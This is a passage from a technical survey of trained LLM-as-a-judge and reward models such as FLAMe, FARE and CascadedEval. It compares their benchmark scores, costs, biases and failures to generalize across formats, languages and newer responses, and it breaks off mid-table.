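The difference in the averages comes entirely from the compassion and egocentric tests. On the other four, the scores add up to 0.29 for both models. FLAMe's egocentric score of 0.38 is hard to interpret. FLAMe wrote none of the responses in the test, which came from the 2023 study, so the score must reflect something other than a preference for its own work. The compassion result is easier to accept as a real advantage, and FLAMe's lower order bias would be useful to anyone running pairwise comparisons.

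Even these differences may partly come from how the researchers compared the models. Vu and colleagues copied GPT-4's CoBBLEr scores from the 2023 study, which used an older GPT-4 and different prompts, while FLAMe received the material in its own training format. A low bias score also doesn't mean that a judge is accurate. Random guessing averages 0.30 on CoBBLEr, slightly better than GPT-4.

### FARE against GPT-5

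The proprietary models in FLAMe's comparison are now old. Xu and colleagues more recently compared FARE with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They also tested gpt-oss-20B, the model from which they trained FARE-20B, and the larger gpt-oss-120B. They scored JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call by consistent accuracy, ProcessBench by F1, and the other benchmarks by ordinary accuracy.

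| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
| PPE Correctness (problems with known answers) | 71.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and differences in style) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| When2Call (use of external tools) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
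| ProcessBench (errors in individual steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench (checking against a reference answer) | 92.0 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 96.1 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |

GPT-5 leads by 12 to 23 points on the first three benchmarks. FARE-20B is level with it on ProcessBench and slightly ahead on When2Call, where FARE-8B scores even higher, at 80.3.

The pattern probably reflects FARE's training data, which included damaged tool calls and mathematical solutions with labeled steps. FARE could learn from these which kinds of errors to look for. On OmniMATH, a set of competition problems and one of the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, FARE-20B scored 79.9 and GPT-5 scored 76.9. On JudgeBench, a judge must pick which of two answers to a difficult question is correct. A judge that can't solve the question may not be able to tell, and training in judging can't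 easily make up for that.

The comparison also depends on which proprietary model the developer would otherwise use. FARE-20B beats GPT-5-nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, on six of the eight benchmarks. The smaller FARE-8B beats GPT-4o on ProcessBench (63.5 to 61.9) and VerifyBench-Hard (78.4 to 72.6). Open judges have therefore overtaken GPT-4o, one of FLAMe's 2024 rivals, on some tasks, but the best proprietary models have also improved. Models newer than GPT-5 may have widened the gap further.

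### Does judge training add less as starting models improve?

If better general models are also better judges, training them to judge might eventually be pointless. FARE's results seem to support this at first, because the weaker starting model gained more from training. FARE-20B, trained from gpt-oss-20B, gained an average of 5.6 points over its starting model across the eight benchmarks, with large gains on When2Call and ProcessBench but only 0.6 points on RM-Bench. FARE-8B, which started from a weaker model, gained an average of 9.3 points and improved more than FARE-20B on seven of the eight.

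But a weak model has more errors to correct. On ProcessBench, the smaller model gained 25 points (from 38.3 to 63.5) and the larger one gained 10.5 (from 73.9 to 84.4), but each closed about 40% of the gap to a perfect score. On JudgeBench, the smaller model closed 14% of the gap and the larger one 12%. By this measure, training helped the two models by similar amounts on both benchmarks.

The smaller model's starting point, an unfinished Qwen model taken after its cold start, also scored unusually low. FARE-8B averages only 4.8 points more than the finished Qwen3-8B, which a developer could prompt instead, and scores slightly lower than it on PPE Correctness, RM-Bench and VerifyBench. Whether the weaker model seems to benefit more therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline.

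*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same recipe on two models from one family. Several large models evaluated pairs of chatbot answers, discussed their disagreements and reached a verdict. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdicts matched the human labels, then trained a single model to write out such a discussion by itself, using SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

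| Starting model | RewardBench before | RewardBench after | RM-Bench before | RM-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.2 | 91.3 | 72.3 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 89.2 |

The larger model gained about one point less on RewardBench and half a point less on RM-Bench, so there is little sign of diminishing returns. However, the RM-Bench gains may be overstated. Xu and colleagues report 79.9 on that benchmark for the smaller Qwen3-8B, above the 72.3 that Qian and colleagues report for Qwen3-14B before training. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings. If Qian and colleagues' setup lowered the untrained models' scores, some of the improvement came from correcting this.

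Training also helped the 8-billion-parameter judge in *FairJudge*, raising its agreement with human raters on the test set of PandaLM, an earlier judge, from 69.6% to 76.8%. The untrained Qwen2.5-72B, about nine times its size, reached 72.8%. GPT-4 scored 75.8% on the same set in Huang and colleagues' tests, but the one-point difference doesn't show that the *FairJudge* model is better, because it could come from the setup. Another judge, JudgeLM-7B, scored 68.2% in one study and 66.8% in the other.

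These results suggest that training still helps, at least for open models up to about 30 billion parameters, but switching to a larger model may help more. The untrained gpt-oss-120B beats FARE-20B on six of eight benchmarks, including the three where GPT-5 has its largest leads. Xu and colleagues did not train a 120-billion-parameter FARE, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap to GPT-5 their method could close.

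### Untrained open models as judges

Qian and colleagues report that most specialized judges do not clearly improve on general models. They compared eight existing judges with four general models on JudgeBench, RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model, had a better average rank than all eight judges. It beat each of them on every benchmark except RewardBench, where three judges scored slightly higher.

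A developer who looked only at RewardBench would greatly overestimate the benefit of a specialized judge such as Skywork-Critic-70B. It scored 90.5 on RewardBench, six points above Llama-3.3-70B, a general model of the same size. Its lead was 2.8 points on JudgeBench and one point on RM-Bench, and it scored slightly lower than Llama-3.3-70B on PPE.

Qian and colleagues' own specialized 14-billion-parameter judge ranked first, ahead of DeepSeek-R1-70B on all four tests, but they did not include a proprietary judge in the comparison. Their ablation suggests that the type of training data matters. Qwen3-14B scored 76.3 on RM-Bench after SFT on bare labels and 83.8 after SFT on panel discussions.

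Some developers may not need a large judge. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained to judge. Each model judged whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time when answering in at most ten tokens. Qwen3-4B came within two percentage points of it. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automatic evaluation does not require large proprietary models.

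The evidence for this conclusion is fairly narrow. Laddha and colleagues gave the judges the correct answer along with the solution, so the judges mainly had to check whether the two agreed. The "true" labels came from a program that made the same comparison. High accuracy can also be easy to achieve when most solutions are correct. On GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets, the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that always answered "correct" would be right about 89% of the time.

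Laddha and colleagues omitted proprietary judges because they are expensive and their results are hard to reproduce. Xu and colleagues' VerifyBench figures partly fill this gap, since that benchmark also provides reference answers. Phi-4 scored 89.4 on the standard version and 56.6 on the hard version, while GPT-5 scored 96.1 and 90.5. A small model not trained as a judge may therefore be good enough for routine checking but not for difficult cases.

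Small models also do less well when there is no correct answer to compare with. Laddha and colleagues had them grade open-ended conversations and measured how closely their rankings matched those of two much larger open models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. Phi-4, the best judge for checking answers, fell to ninth place with a correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57.

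### Reasons to run one's own judge

Even if GPT-5 is more accurate, a developer may prefer a judge that runs on local hardware. Cost is the most obvious reason. Laddha and colleagues write the price of N judgments from a commercial service as:

cost = N × (α × B_in + β × B)

Here B_in is the number of tokens in the prompt, B is the number in the judge's output, and α and β are the prices per token. Suppose a team needs a million judgments with prompts of 1,500 tokens. At invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the judgments would cost $1,580 with ten-token verdicts and $9,500 with 1,000-token critiques. Showing each pair in both orders would double either figure. These costs matter most in reinforcement learning, where the judge may have to assess new outputs throughout training.

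Laddha and colleagues estimate that cutting the output from 8,192 tokens to ten makes judging nearly 800 times cheaper. This assumes the cost of the prompt is negligible. At the prices above, judging would be about 42 times cheaper, because the service charges the same for the prompt in both cases.

A local judge also costs money, for hardware and any training. Its speed also depends on how much it writes. Qian and colleagues' judge took 1.5 minutes per 100 examples because it writes out a full panel discussion, whereas Think-J, a judge with more than twice as many parameters, took one minute. The original panel of separate models took 2.9 minutes. Xu and colleagues designed FARE for speed, partly by not starting from models that reason at length. FARE-20B also uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token.

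A proprietary judge can also make results hard to reproduce, because a company may change a model without telling its users. Even an announced upgrade can make a judge worse at some tasks. In Vu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 outscored the newer GPT-4o on six of 12 benchmarks. On SummFeedback, GPT-4's grades exactly matched the human ones 46.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4o. A team that switched between them mid-project might think the quality of its summaries had changed when only the judge had changed. With a local model, the team can keep the same weights for as long as it needs them.

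Privacy is also a concern because prompts sent to an outside service may contain medical records or unpublished work. Some companies ban using their models' outputs to build competing models, which might rule out using them as reward models, since their verdicts would help train another system.

Most of these are reasons to use an open model, but not to train one. A team can run gpt-oss-120B locally, keep its version fixed and protect its data without training a judge. Training is worthwhile if it lets a smaller model do the same work or adapts a judge to an unusual task. FARE-20B slightly outscored gpt-oss-120B on ProcessBench with one-sixth as many parameters. Qian and colleagues adapted their judge to each benchmark using 200 to 500 labeled examples from related datasets, which raised its JudgeBench accuracy from 74.5% to 77.9%.

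### CascadedEval: paying only for the uncertain cases

A developer can also combine a local judge with a proprietary one. Huang and colleagues proposed CascadedEval after finding that fine-tuned judges did poorly outside the tasks they had trained on. The local judge evaluates every case first, and GPT-4 re-evaluates only the half on which the local judge is least confident, which halves the API cost.

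To measure confidence, Huang and colleagues use the probabilities that the judge assigns to possible words as it writes. The formula is the average entropy of its output:

SE = −(1/T) × Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

T is the number of tokens in the judgment, and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. Low entropy means most of the judge's probability is on a few tokens. For a one-token verdict, probabilities of 95% for A and 5% for B give an entropy of 0.20, while 60% and 40% give 0.67.

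A judge might be confident for reasons unrelated to its training, for example when any language model would strongly favor the same answer. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the original model's entropy from the trained judge's. If the original model was evenly split between A and B in both examples, its entropy was 0.69, and the differences are −0.49 and −0.02. Training made the judge much more certain in the first example, which suggests that the example resembles its training data. CascadedEval would keep that verdict and send the other example to GPT-4.

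They tried this with two fine-tuned judges on four test sets:

| Local judge | Average alone | Average with CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 |

Huang and colleagues describe the combined accuracy as on par with GPT-4, though the averages are 1.4 and 1.7 points lower, which is still a good result for half the price. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 should raise JudgeLM's average only to about 74.3, so the confidence measure accounts for roughly three additional points. Subtracting the original model's entropy contributed little. On the cases each measure marked as confident, JudgeLM was slightly more accurate with simple entropy, and Auto-J was slightly more accurate with the adjusted version.

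The cascade keeps some of the disadvantages of a proprietary judge, because half the texts still go to an outside company and the results can change when that company updates its model. Huang and colleagues suggest that human raters could instead take the cases where the local judge is least confident. Neither arrangement corrects errors that the local judge makes with high confidence, because those cases are not passed on.

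## Where the carry-over breaks down

Huang and colleagues proposed CascadedEval because the fine-tuned judges they tested did badly on tasks unlike their training data. Each judge was trained on a single collection of ratings in one or two formats, a much narrower base than FLAMe's. Their failures still indicate which problems training on a larger pool of ratings has to prevent.

### A new rating format

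JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two responses, Prometheus to grade one response at a time, and Auto-J to do both. Huang and colleagues ran each judge on the other judges' test sets, changing its prompt only slightly. The first three columns below show the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last shows the correlation between the judge's grades and those in the test, where 1 would be a perfect match.

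| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each response separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Prometheus-13B did better than GPT-4 on its own test but got only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs right. That is so far below chance that it probably often failed to return a usable choice. Having it grade each response separately and then comparing the two grades raised its accuracy to 54.2% with no further training. So part of the problem was the answer format, but even with this fix Prometheus was 30 points behind GPT-4.

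Performance fell less when judges moved from one set of pairs to another. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. JudgeLM scored 14 points lower on PandaLM's pairs than on its own, but GPT-4 also scored 8 points lower, so PandaLM's test may be harder. The labels also came from different sources, since GPT-4 labeled JudgeLM's test and people labeled PandaLM's. All four judges did worse on conversations with several turns, scoring between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

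The worst results came from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes four adversarial sets of response pairs. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, perhaps because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, and GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a judge that scores 16.5% consistently prefers the wrong response. The comparison with GPT-4 can't show whether fine-tuning created this preference, because the judges started from much weaker models that may already have had it.

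### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that sorts one kind of input into a fixed set of labels and has lost its general ability to follow instructions.

The researchers first tried changing the instructions. Auto-J was right on 58.3% of a set of factual questions when its prompt asked about factual errors, and on 59.6% with its usual general prompt. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. The researchers conclude that Auto-J and Prometheus no longer respond to the criterion in the prompt. But in their own results on safety comparisons from SALAD-Bench, a prompt that asked about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J still responded to at least that criterion.

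When prompted to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM also failed to do so and kept to the output format they had learned. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68.2% to 41.1%. The examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%, which makes JudgeLM's drop weaker evidence of poor transfer.

Their last experiment compared two models that they trained on the same data. One was DeBERTa, a language model about one-twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter judges, which they trained to output only a label or a score. The other was Vicuna-7B, a chatbot model, which they trained to write its judgments as text.

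| Training and test data | Vicuna-7B, writing its judgments | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (accuracy) | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| PandaLM (accuracy) | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| Auto-J (agreement) | 47.6 | 31.7 |
| Prometheus (correlation) | 0.83 | 0.84 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the larger model on three of the four tests. The two models' grades on the Prometheus test correlated at 0.95 with each other but only about 0.62 with GPT-4's.

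These results show that a judge can do well on in-domain tests without the general abilities of a large language model. They don't prove that Vicuna lost those abilities, because two models trained on the same labels will tend to agree whatever else they can do. The tests on unfamiliar formats are better evidence of such a loss.

Huang and colleagues attribute the breakdown to training on one task with one fixed prompt, which a pool like FLAMe's avoids. FLAMe's tasks cover four formats and come with different instructions, so a model that ignored its instructions would get many training examples wrong. Auto-J's results fit this reasoning. It was the only one of the four judges trained on two formats, and on each other judge's test it did better than the two remaining judges. But Auto-J had also learned from human labels and was larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM, which may also explain its results.

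The evidence for FLAMe comes from Vu and colleagues' own tests. These include RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which bears directly on the LLMBar problem because most of its pairs come from LLMBar. FLAMe-24B scored below GPT-4 there but well above chance, so it doesn't prefer the polished wrong answer most of the time. The model it was trained from scored only 5 points lower, though, so training on the pooled judgments mostly preserved a strength the model already had.

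An outside group could settle more of this by running the cross-tests on FLAMe or on a new judge trained on a rebuilt pool.

### Many tasks in a single format

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question using models that judge images. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that takes images and text, on about 34,000 examples from six datasets. For each example, the judge had to give a binary verdict on a single image, such as whether it was safe or matched its caption. They trained one version of the judge on all six tasks with SFT and another on the same tasks with reinforcement learning.

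They then tested both on MJ-Bench, where the judge chooses the better of two images. The criteria, caption match and safety, were familiar from training, but the pairwise format was new. The scores are macro-F1, which weights the two possible answers equally.

| Judge | Caption match | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no judge training | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| SFT on six tasks | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on six tasks | 60.6 | 82.2 |

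SFT lowered the model's safety score by almost 24 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 9. A developer could not have foreseen this from the ordinary test results. The SFT and reinforcement learning judges scored within 2 points of each other on five of the six tasks in the training pool, and the SFT judge was ahead by 4 points on the sixth, which was about unsafe images.

Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with teaching the model the logic behind the verdicts. But they also told the RL judge to reason before answering, while they told the SFT judge to answer in one word. The reasoning alone might have helped the model handle a second image. Comparing the RL judge with an SFT judge trained on written reasoning would have separated the two explanations.

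Wu and colleagues' result shows that adding tasks to a training pool can't replace adding formats. It doesn't refute the case for FLAMe, which was trained on pairs as well as single responses. But FLAMe's pool still lacks some combinations of task and format. For example, it has no task that involves choosing the more faithful of two summaries. If FLAMe did much worse at that than at checking the same summaries one at a time, the same problem would apply to mixed pools too.

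### Newer models writing the responses

Ratings also become outdated. Much of FLAMe's pool consists of human ratings of text from older models, while developers usually want to judge the output of a new one. Singh and colleagues measured how much this matters, using responses from nine open models.

Each model answered every question 20 times. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields. The models fell into two groups. On DeepScaleR, the "weak" models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the "strong" models, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time. The strong models were mostly newer.

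Each test pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better writer. The weak and strong sets used the same questions. The team trained judges on one set or the other, with critiques written by GPT-4o, and measured consistent accuracy. They defined two quantities:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

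RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

J_weak is a judge trained on weak models' responses, and Acc_strong is accuracy on strong models' responses. FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it judges newer responses, and RefreshAdvantage is the gain from training a new judge on those newer responses. The table gives results for mathematics questions that were not in the training data, with differences calculated before rounding.

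| Judge and training | Old judge, weak responses | Old judge, strong responses | FutureProof | New judge, strong responses | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.8 | 27.8 | −3.0 | | |
| SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | −4.2 | 42.2 | +0.3 |
| DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | −5.5 | 40.9 | +7.0 |
| SFT and DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | −3.2 | 59.3 | +4.0 |
| Ministral-8B, untrained | 33.8 | 29.1 | −4.7 | | |
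| SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | −4.0 | 43.9 | +2.0 |
| DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | −1.5 | 59.2 | +4.3 |
| SFT and DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | −3.5 | 60.9 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-24B, untrained | 40.8 | 38.0 | −2.7 | | |
| SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | −0.9 | 47.7 | +1.1 |
| DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | −3.2 | 69.7 | +4.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | −6.2 | 71.1 | +5.9 |

Every trained judge did worse on the stronger models' responses, with an average drop of 3.6 points, but the untrained models dropped almost as much, by an average of 3.5. Strong models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. Singh and colleagues take the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalize, but FutureProof can't distinguish a judge going out of date from mistakes becoming harder to spot.

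RefreshAdvantage is a better measure because it compares both judges on the same test. It is positive in all nine cases. The gains from SFT are small enough to be chance, since the margin of error for one score on 2,500 pairs is about 2 points. With DPO, alone or combined with SFT, a fresh judge gains between 4.0 and 7.6 points. Singh and colleagues write that larger judges benefit more, and report a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral-24B with DPO. But their table of raw scores gives 4.4 for that judge, almost the same as for Ministral-8B, so the raw scores don't support the claim.

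Much of what judges learned from older, weaker responses carried over to strong ones. DPO on weak responses raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on strong responses from 29.1% to 54.9%, about 86% of the gain from training on strong responses, which raised it to 59.2%. The share was the same for Mistral-24B but only 47% for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning, switching from weak to strong training responses added less, between 1.3 and 4.4 points.

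Replacing an old judge with a new one loses little performance. When judging weak models' responses, judges trained on strong responses scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak ones.

Training the old judge a little more on new responses takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues recommend this as a balanced compromise because it brings FutureProof closer to zero. For Ministral-8B, however, the gap between strong and weak responses narrowed only because accuracy on weak ones, the judge's original task, fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. Accuracy on strong ones stayed at about 54.8%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.3 points on strong responses but was still 3.7 points behind a judge trained on them from the start.

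These results support the FARE team's preference for datasets from 2024 or later. They may also understate the problem for older pools, because the weak and strong models in this study were close in age. A judge trained on GPT-3's summaries would face a much bigger change when rating a current model's work.

### New questions

Singh and colleagues also compared the judge's accuracy on new responses to questions from its training set with its accuracy on new responses to questions outside it. Mistral-24B, trained with SFT and DPO on strong responses, was right on 81.3% of pairs when the question was in the training set and 71.1% when it wasn't. The untrained model scored 37.7% on the training-set questions and 38.0% on the others, so the training-set questions weren't any easier.

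Judges trained with SFT alone usually had a smaller drop in score on new questions, but they had learned less in training. Mistral-24B with SFT scored 50.1% on familiar questions and 47.7% on new ones.

The likely reason is that the judge has memorized answers. If its training data included a problem whose solution is 42, it can reject a response that ends in 36 without checking the steps. This is useful to a team that always tests its models on the same questions, but it makes the judge look more accurate than it will be on other questions. If FLAMe's training data and RewardBench share mathematics problems, memorization could explain some of FLAMe's high Reasoning score on that benchmark.

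### Shortcuts in the training labels

A judge may learn to rely on something that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found an extreme case among judges of AI agents. These judges read a log of everything an agent did during a failed task and must name the step where the agent went wrong.

The test used 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that does household chores in a text-based game. In one log, the agent looks for a book, fails to find it, and then declares that it is ready to put the book on the sofa. A judge should catch this by comparing the claim with the earlier steps. The benchmark's errors were produced deliberately, by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue.

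This procedure accidentally revealed which step was faulty. In 310 of the 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step, and the later steps contain only actions and observations. Someone could therefore find the faulty step 99.7% of the time by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading what any step says.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these logs and tested them on tasks absent from their training data. Both scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training. Xu and Gao then had another model write plausible reasoning for all the steps after the error. The error stayed in the same place, so the right answer didn't change.

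| Judge | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 |

The smaller model had learned almost nothing except where the reasoning stops. A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added a generic sentence to every step before the error, which left that clue in place, and the two fine-tuned models they tested did no worse.

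The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge still got about two-thirds of the logs right after the change, more than GPT-4.1's 54.7%. It may have learned something real about errors, or it may be relying on a second clue in the logs, the wording of the faulty step. A simple classifier that counts words and reads each step by itself found the error in all 311 original logs and in 91% of the altered ones. The classifier can't compare a claim with an earlier step, so the larger judge may not be doing that either.

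Errors that researchers insert may be especially likely to leave such clues. On AFTraj, another benchmark of agent logs, Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3-8B. It located 77.8% of inserted errors but only 30.9% of errors that agents made themselves. GPT-4.1, without training, located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. Part of the classifier's gap may come from subject matter, because all the coding errors were inserted. Among logs that weren't about coding or mathematics, the gap shrank to 8.5 points and could have been due to chance.

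FARE's training data includes tool calls that a program damaged on purpose, so FARE may also have learned to detect signs of the damage instead of judging whether a call is correct. Pooling varied datasets may dilute a clue that occurs in only one of them. But it may not, because every task in FLAMe's pool has its own instructions, and a model can use these to recognize the dataset and apply a different shortcut to each. Developers can test for this by changing the suspected clue while keeping the right answer the same. For example, in mathematics pairs where the correct solution is nearly always shorter, they could pad the correct solutions with harmless text and see whether the judge's choice changes.

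### Other languages

FLAMe was trained mainly on English data, which could also limit it in other languages. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for judges that read images as well as text. They used Gemini-3-Pro to translate questions and pairs of answers from English into 24 other languages, then asked 22 models to pick the better answer of each pair. The table shows five of the models' accuracy on general questions about images.

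| Judge | English | Kazakh | Average of 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 50.1 | 52.5 | 49.5 |

GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in every language. The open models mostly stayed accurate in widely used languages but lost 8 to 10 points in Kazakh, which has much less training text. Some of that loss may come from the translations. With a weaker translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1%, so even a few errors in the Kazakh text could lower accuracy.

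LLaVA-Critic-7B is the only one of the 22 models trained specifically to judge, and its training was in English. Its scores can't be used to measure transfer between languages, because its judgments were no better than chance even in English.

Laskar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on translated preference pairs, using only the verdicts. On the benchmark, the fine-tuned model was 14 points more accurate than the untrained model when both gave only a verdict, and 10 points more accurate than the untrained model when the latter explained its choice. This is a large gain for a simple method, and the test pairs came from a different dataset than the training pairs. A comparison with a judge trained on the English pairs alone would show how much of the gain depended on the other languages.

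### Longer texts and other tastes

Two 900-token answers would leave only about 250 tokens for the instructions and any source material in one of FLAMe's 2,048-token training examples. The DeBERTa classifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment had a limit of just 512 tokens. It scored 16 points below Vicuna on the Auto-J test but nearly matched it elsewhere, and Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the Auto-J examples were too long for it. If the end of a response is cut off, a judge may miss the final answer.

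Users also differ in what they want. One may like a two-line answer and another a full explanation, but a judge trained on pooled preferences will tend to favor whatever most of its raters liked. A user can state a preference in the instructions, but this works only if the judge responds to them. Auto-J did so on one safety benchmark but not on factual questions. The best model scores 49.3% on RMGAP, a benchmark of how reward models handle differing tastes.

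## Turning an autorater into a reward model with little extra data

A general-purpose autorater may do fairly well on a new task but still not well enough for the developer who needs it. Vu and colleagues tried two ways of adapting FLAMe to reward modeling, with RewardBench as the target. The adapted autoraters still output "A" or "B" instead of scoring each response.

### FLAMe-RM: fifty more steps

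FLAMe-RM is FLAMe after 50 more training steps, all on pairwise comparisons. Vu and colleagues mixed four datasets in equal shares: HelpSteer, PRM800K (mathematics), CommitPack (code) and the harmlessness part of HH RLHF. At 8 examples per step, the 50 steps used 400 examples, or about 100 from each dataset. FLAMe had already been trained on all four, so these steps only shifted the balance of its training data.

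The table shows the results on RewardBench, along with those of FLAMe-Opt-RM, the product of the other method.

| Category | Starting model | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Chat Hard | 61.2 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 55.3 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 86.2 |
| Reasoning | 45.2 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

FLAMe-RM's overall gain of 1.8 points comes almost entirely from Chat Hard, where it got 43 more of the 456 pairs right than FLAMe. That difference is too large to be chance, even if the two models had no mistakes in common. FLAMe-RM also got 8 more of the 740 Safety pairs right, but it got 9 fewer of the 358 Chat pairs right and scored nearly a point lower on Reasoning.

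Chat Hard improved most, which is odd. In most of its pairs, a polished answer misses the point of the instruction, and none of the four datasets specializes in such pairs. Vu and colleagues don't explain the gain. It may simply come from practice at comparing answers, since all of the extra 400 examples are pairwise, compared with less than two-fifths of FLAMe's pool.

FLAMe-RM ranked sixth on the public RewardBench leaderboard in July 2024. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a dedicated reward model with about 14 times as many parameters, led with a score of 92.2. Nemotron scored 87.1 in the Chat Hard category, where FLAMe-RM closed less than half of the gap between FLAMe and Nemotron.

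### FLAMe-Opt-RM: reweighting the pool

The other method starts again from PaLM-2-24B and changes how much of the training data comes from each task. FLAMe needed long training to do well on RewardBench, and Vu and colleagues attribute this to proportional mixing, which gave some of the most useful tasks too few examples. Trying every possible mixture of the 102 tasks is infeasible, since even just including or excluding each task gives about 5 × 10^30 combinations.

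They therefore measured the effect of each task separately, with a short extra training run that they call a tail-patch. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model on the ordinary mixture for a while, and stop when it does decently on every RewardBench category but could still improve.
2. For each task in the pool, take a fresh copy of this partly trained model and train it on that task alone, for up to 3,000 steps.
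3. Test each copy on five parts of RewardBench: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, mathematics and code. Rate the task on each part. It gets +2 if the score rises a lot and stays up, +1 if it rises slightly, 0 if it barely changes and −1 if it gets much worse.
4. Sort the tasks into seven bundles according to these results.
5. Give each task a weight that depends on its bundles.
6. Train the original PaLM-2-24B on the reweighted pool for 5,000 steps.

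Vu and colleagues started the tail-patches from a partly trained model because they expected it to have already learned from the pool as a whole, so that training on a useful task would close the remaining gap to good performance. They did not compare this with starting from the original model.

The bundles and weights are as follows:

| Bundle | Tasks that belong to it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Generally helpful | Ratings add up to 5 or more | 100,000 |
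| Chat | Among the most helpful for Chat, with a score above 95% | 30,000 |
| Chat Hard | The same for Chat Hard, above 66% | 30,000 |
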